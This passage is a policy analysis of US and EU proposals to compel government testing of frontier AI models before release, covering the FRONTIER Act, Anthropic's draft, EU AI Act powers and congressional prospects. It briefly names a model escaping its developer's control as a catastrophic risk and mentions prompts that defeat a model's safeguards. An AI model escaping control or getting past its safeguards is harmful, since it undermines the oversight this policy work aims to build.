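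Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the bill with her, hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December, and she may go ahead without him.

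### Who would decide to stop a model

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a more direct power in September 2026. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, hadn't published a text or settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

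Under Anthropic's draft, Baker Botts explains, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

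Anthropic has an interest in this design because it lost two models because of a Commerce Department letter that no judge had reviewed. The design also suits its competitors, and a judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. But the government would have to persuade a judge before anyone had been harmed, and it would depend on tests by the developer and outside evaluators for its evidence.

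Other proposals would act earlier or later than a test before release:

- H.R. 8094, which GovInfo publishes, would require developers to disclose information about models, including their testing, before commercial deployment.
- Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents.
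- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public from it.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the last three of these four proposals. Only Warner's proposal deals with testing by a government agency, and developers would have to take part in a process led by NIST only if Congress required it.

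### The European Commission's power to evaluate

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the European Commission a power that no US agency clearly has. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider hasn't supplied enough information to check that the provider is following the law. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

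Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is $600 million. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act meets every condition for compelled testing except timing, because it probably doesn't apply before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and another provision exempts testing and development before that point. The Commission could demand access to a company's earlier models, but a new one would generally have to reach the EU market first.

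Article 55 of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act's preamble says they should do this particularly before a model first goes on the market. So European law expects developers to test their own models before release and lets officials test them afterward. If the refusing developer launched in Europe and the United States simultaneously, the Commission could demand access to the model the next day. A developer that stayed out of Europe wouldn't have to comply.

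### Government testers or private auditors

Gottheimer accepts that outside organizations can help developers assess their models but argues that these organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is persuasive for weapons, because evaluators need to know which details of a pathogen or an attack are dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret. The NSA also knows more than most private companies about what foreign hackers can already do, and its staff don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

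Private auditors can pay more and hire faster than CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the sponsors' June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and written its voluntary work into law. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out and relies on verifiers, whom the developers would hire.

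The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards against verifiers' conflicts of interest. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and send its reports to Commerce at the same time as to the developer. It could lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and might drop one that kept recommending expensive fixes. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would risk a claim over a billion-dollar attack without that protection, but the protection also removes one of the main reasons to be careful.

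Congress could use both government experts and private auditors as testers. Government experts are better placed to find out whether a model can help make a weapon, and private auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures all year. A bill that used auditors for both jobs would save public money, but officials would learn about the most dangerous abilities secondhand.

### Approval or a deadline

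Under an approval system, a developer can't release a model until officials approve it. This gives officials time to finish difficult tests and gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate. But officials are probably more likely to lose their jobs for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one by three months. Reviews therefore tend to get longer, and the people who would have benefited from an earlier release rarely know it.

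A deadline makes the government bear the consequences of delay, because a developer can release its model if officials run out of time. Several companies may submit models in the same month, or evaluators may find something alarming on the last day. The American AI Security Act provides for such cases by allowing a single extension. If the NSA had too few staff, though, the models that received the least testing might be those submitted at the busiest time rather than the safest ones.

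A testing law could follow a compromise used in US merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, a period officials can extend by asking for more documents. They may then merge unless the government persuades a judge to stop them. A testing law could combine the deadline in Gottheimer's bill with the judge's role in Anthropic's draft. The government would have a right to run its own test, and a company would know when its wait would end. This seems a better design than open-ended approval, provided that Congress paid for enough evaluators and that judges could act within days.

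### Delay, leaks and political misuse

Supporters of mandatory review point first to companies that don't volunteer for testing. In his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Josh Gottheimer said that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". A developer earns money by releasing a model early, but an attack that uses the model may hit a hospital that never bought it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits for a test can lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring every frontier developer to wait would remove that disadvantage.

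Opponents respond that delaying a release also harms people. A model that helps attackers find software flaws can help defenders find and fix them, so a 60-day wait would leave hospitals and power companies without a useful defense. Foreign developers that stayed out of the US market wouldn't have to wait, and neither would anyone using models whose weights are already public. Frequent updates would cause more delays if officials treated each one as a substantial modification.

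A mandatory government test might delay a well-organized developer by only a few days if it started early enough, while the developer was still preparing the release. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its preview, and most of the government's work could have fit into the company's own schedule during that time. The longer delay came from the limits on release that followed.

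Leaks are a more serious objection to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill than to one that provides only access, because a copy of the weights in a government laboratory gives thieves another place to steal them from. The government's record is a reason for caution. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA, and attackers built one into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Congress could reduce the risk by having evaluators work on the developer's computers, but the evaluators would still learn which prompts defeat a model's safeguards, and an agency that hacks foreign governments might be tempted to keep a useful one secret.

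An administration could also use tests to reward friends and punish critics. Judge Lin has already found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation and could issue an emergency order over the Under Secretary's objections. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers such broad subjects, including harm to "healthy labor markets", that a hostile official could always find more questions to ask.

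Supporters can point out that the administration has already held back models through an export letter and an informal request, with no published standard and no court ruling on either. A statute can require written reasons, a time limit and review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary notify Congress within three days of an emergency order and prove the case for it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. These protections wouldn't stop a determined president from abusing the power, but they would give a developer more grounds to challenge an order in court than Anthropic had in June.

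Mandatory tests could also make people too confident that a model is safe. A model that fails to break into a simulated network in two weeks may succeed in three, or after a user finds a better prompt. A government review would be most useful if evaluators reported what they had tried and for how long, without declaring the model safe.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They take control when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then expire, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan presented as a defense against extreme risks from future models.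 That bill expired when Congress ended a few weeks later without passing it.

The new Democratic majorities are too small to make testing compulsory without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Trump has so far preferred voluntary testing. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

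Gottheimer's bill and the FRONTIER Act both have sponsors from each party, and in November more than two dozen House members joined a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Democrats have not yet agreed on how to organize their work on AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

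The annual defense bill gives Congress one more chance to legislate on AI before the session ends. At the start of December, lawmakers from both parties were trying to add restrictions on exports of advanced chips to the bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. None of the chip bills under discussion would require a developer to submit a model for testing. In the next Congress, Gottheimer wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure and get a bill through the House that the Senate can also accept.
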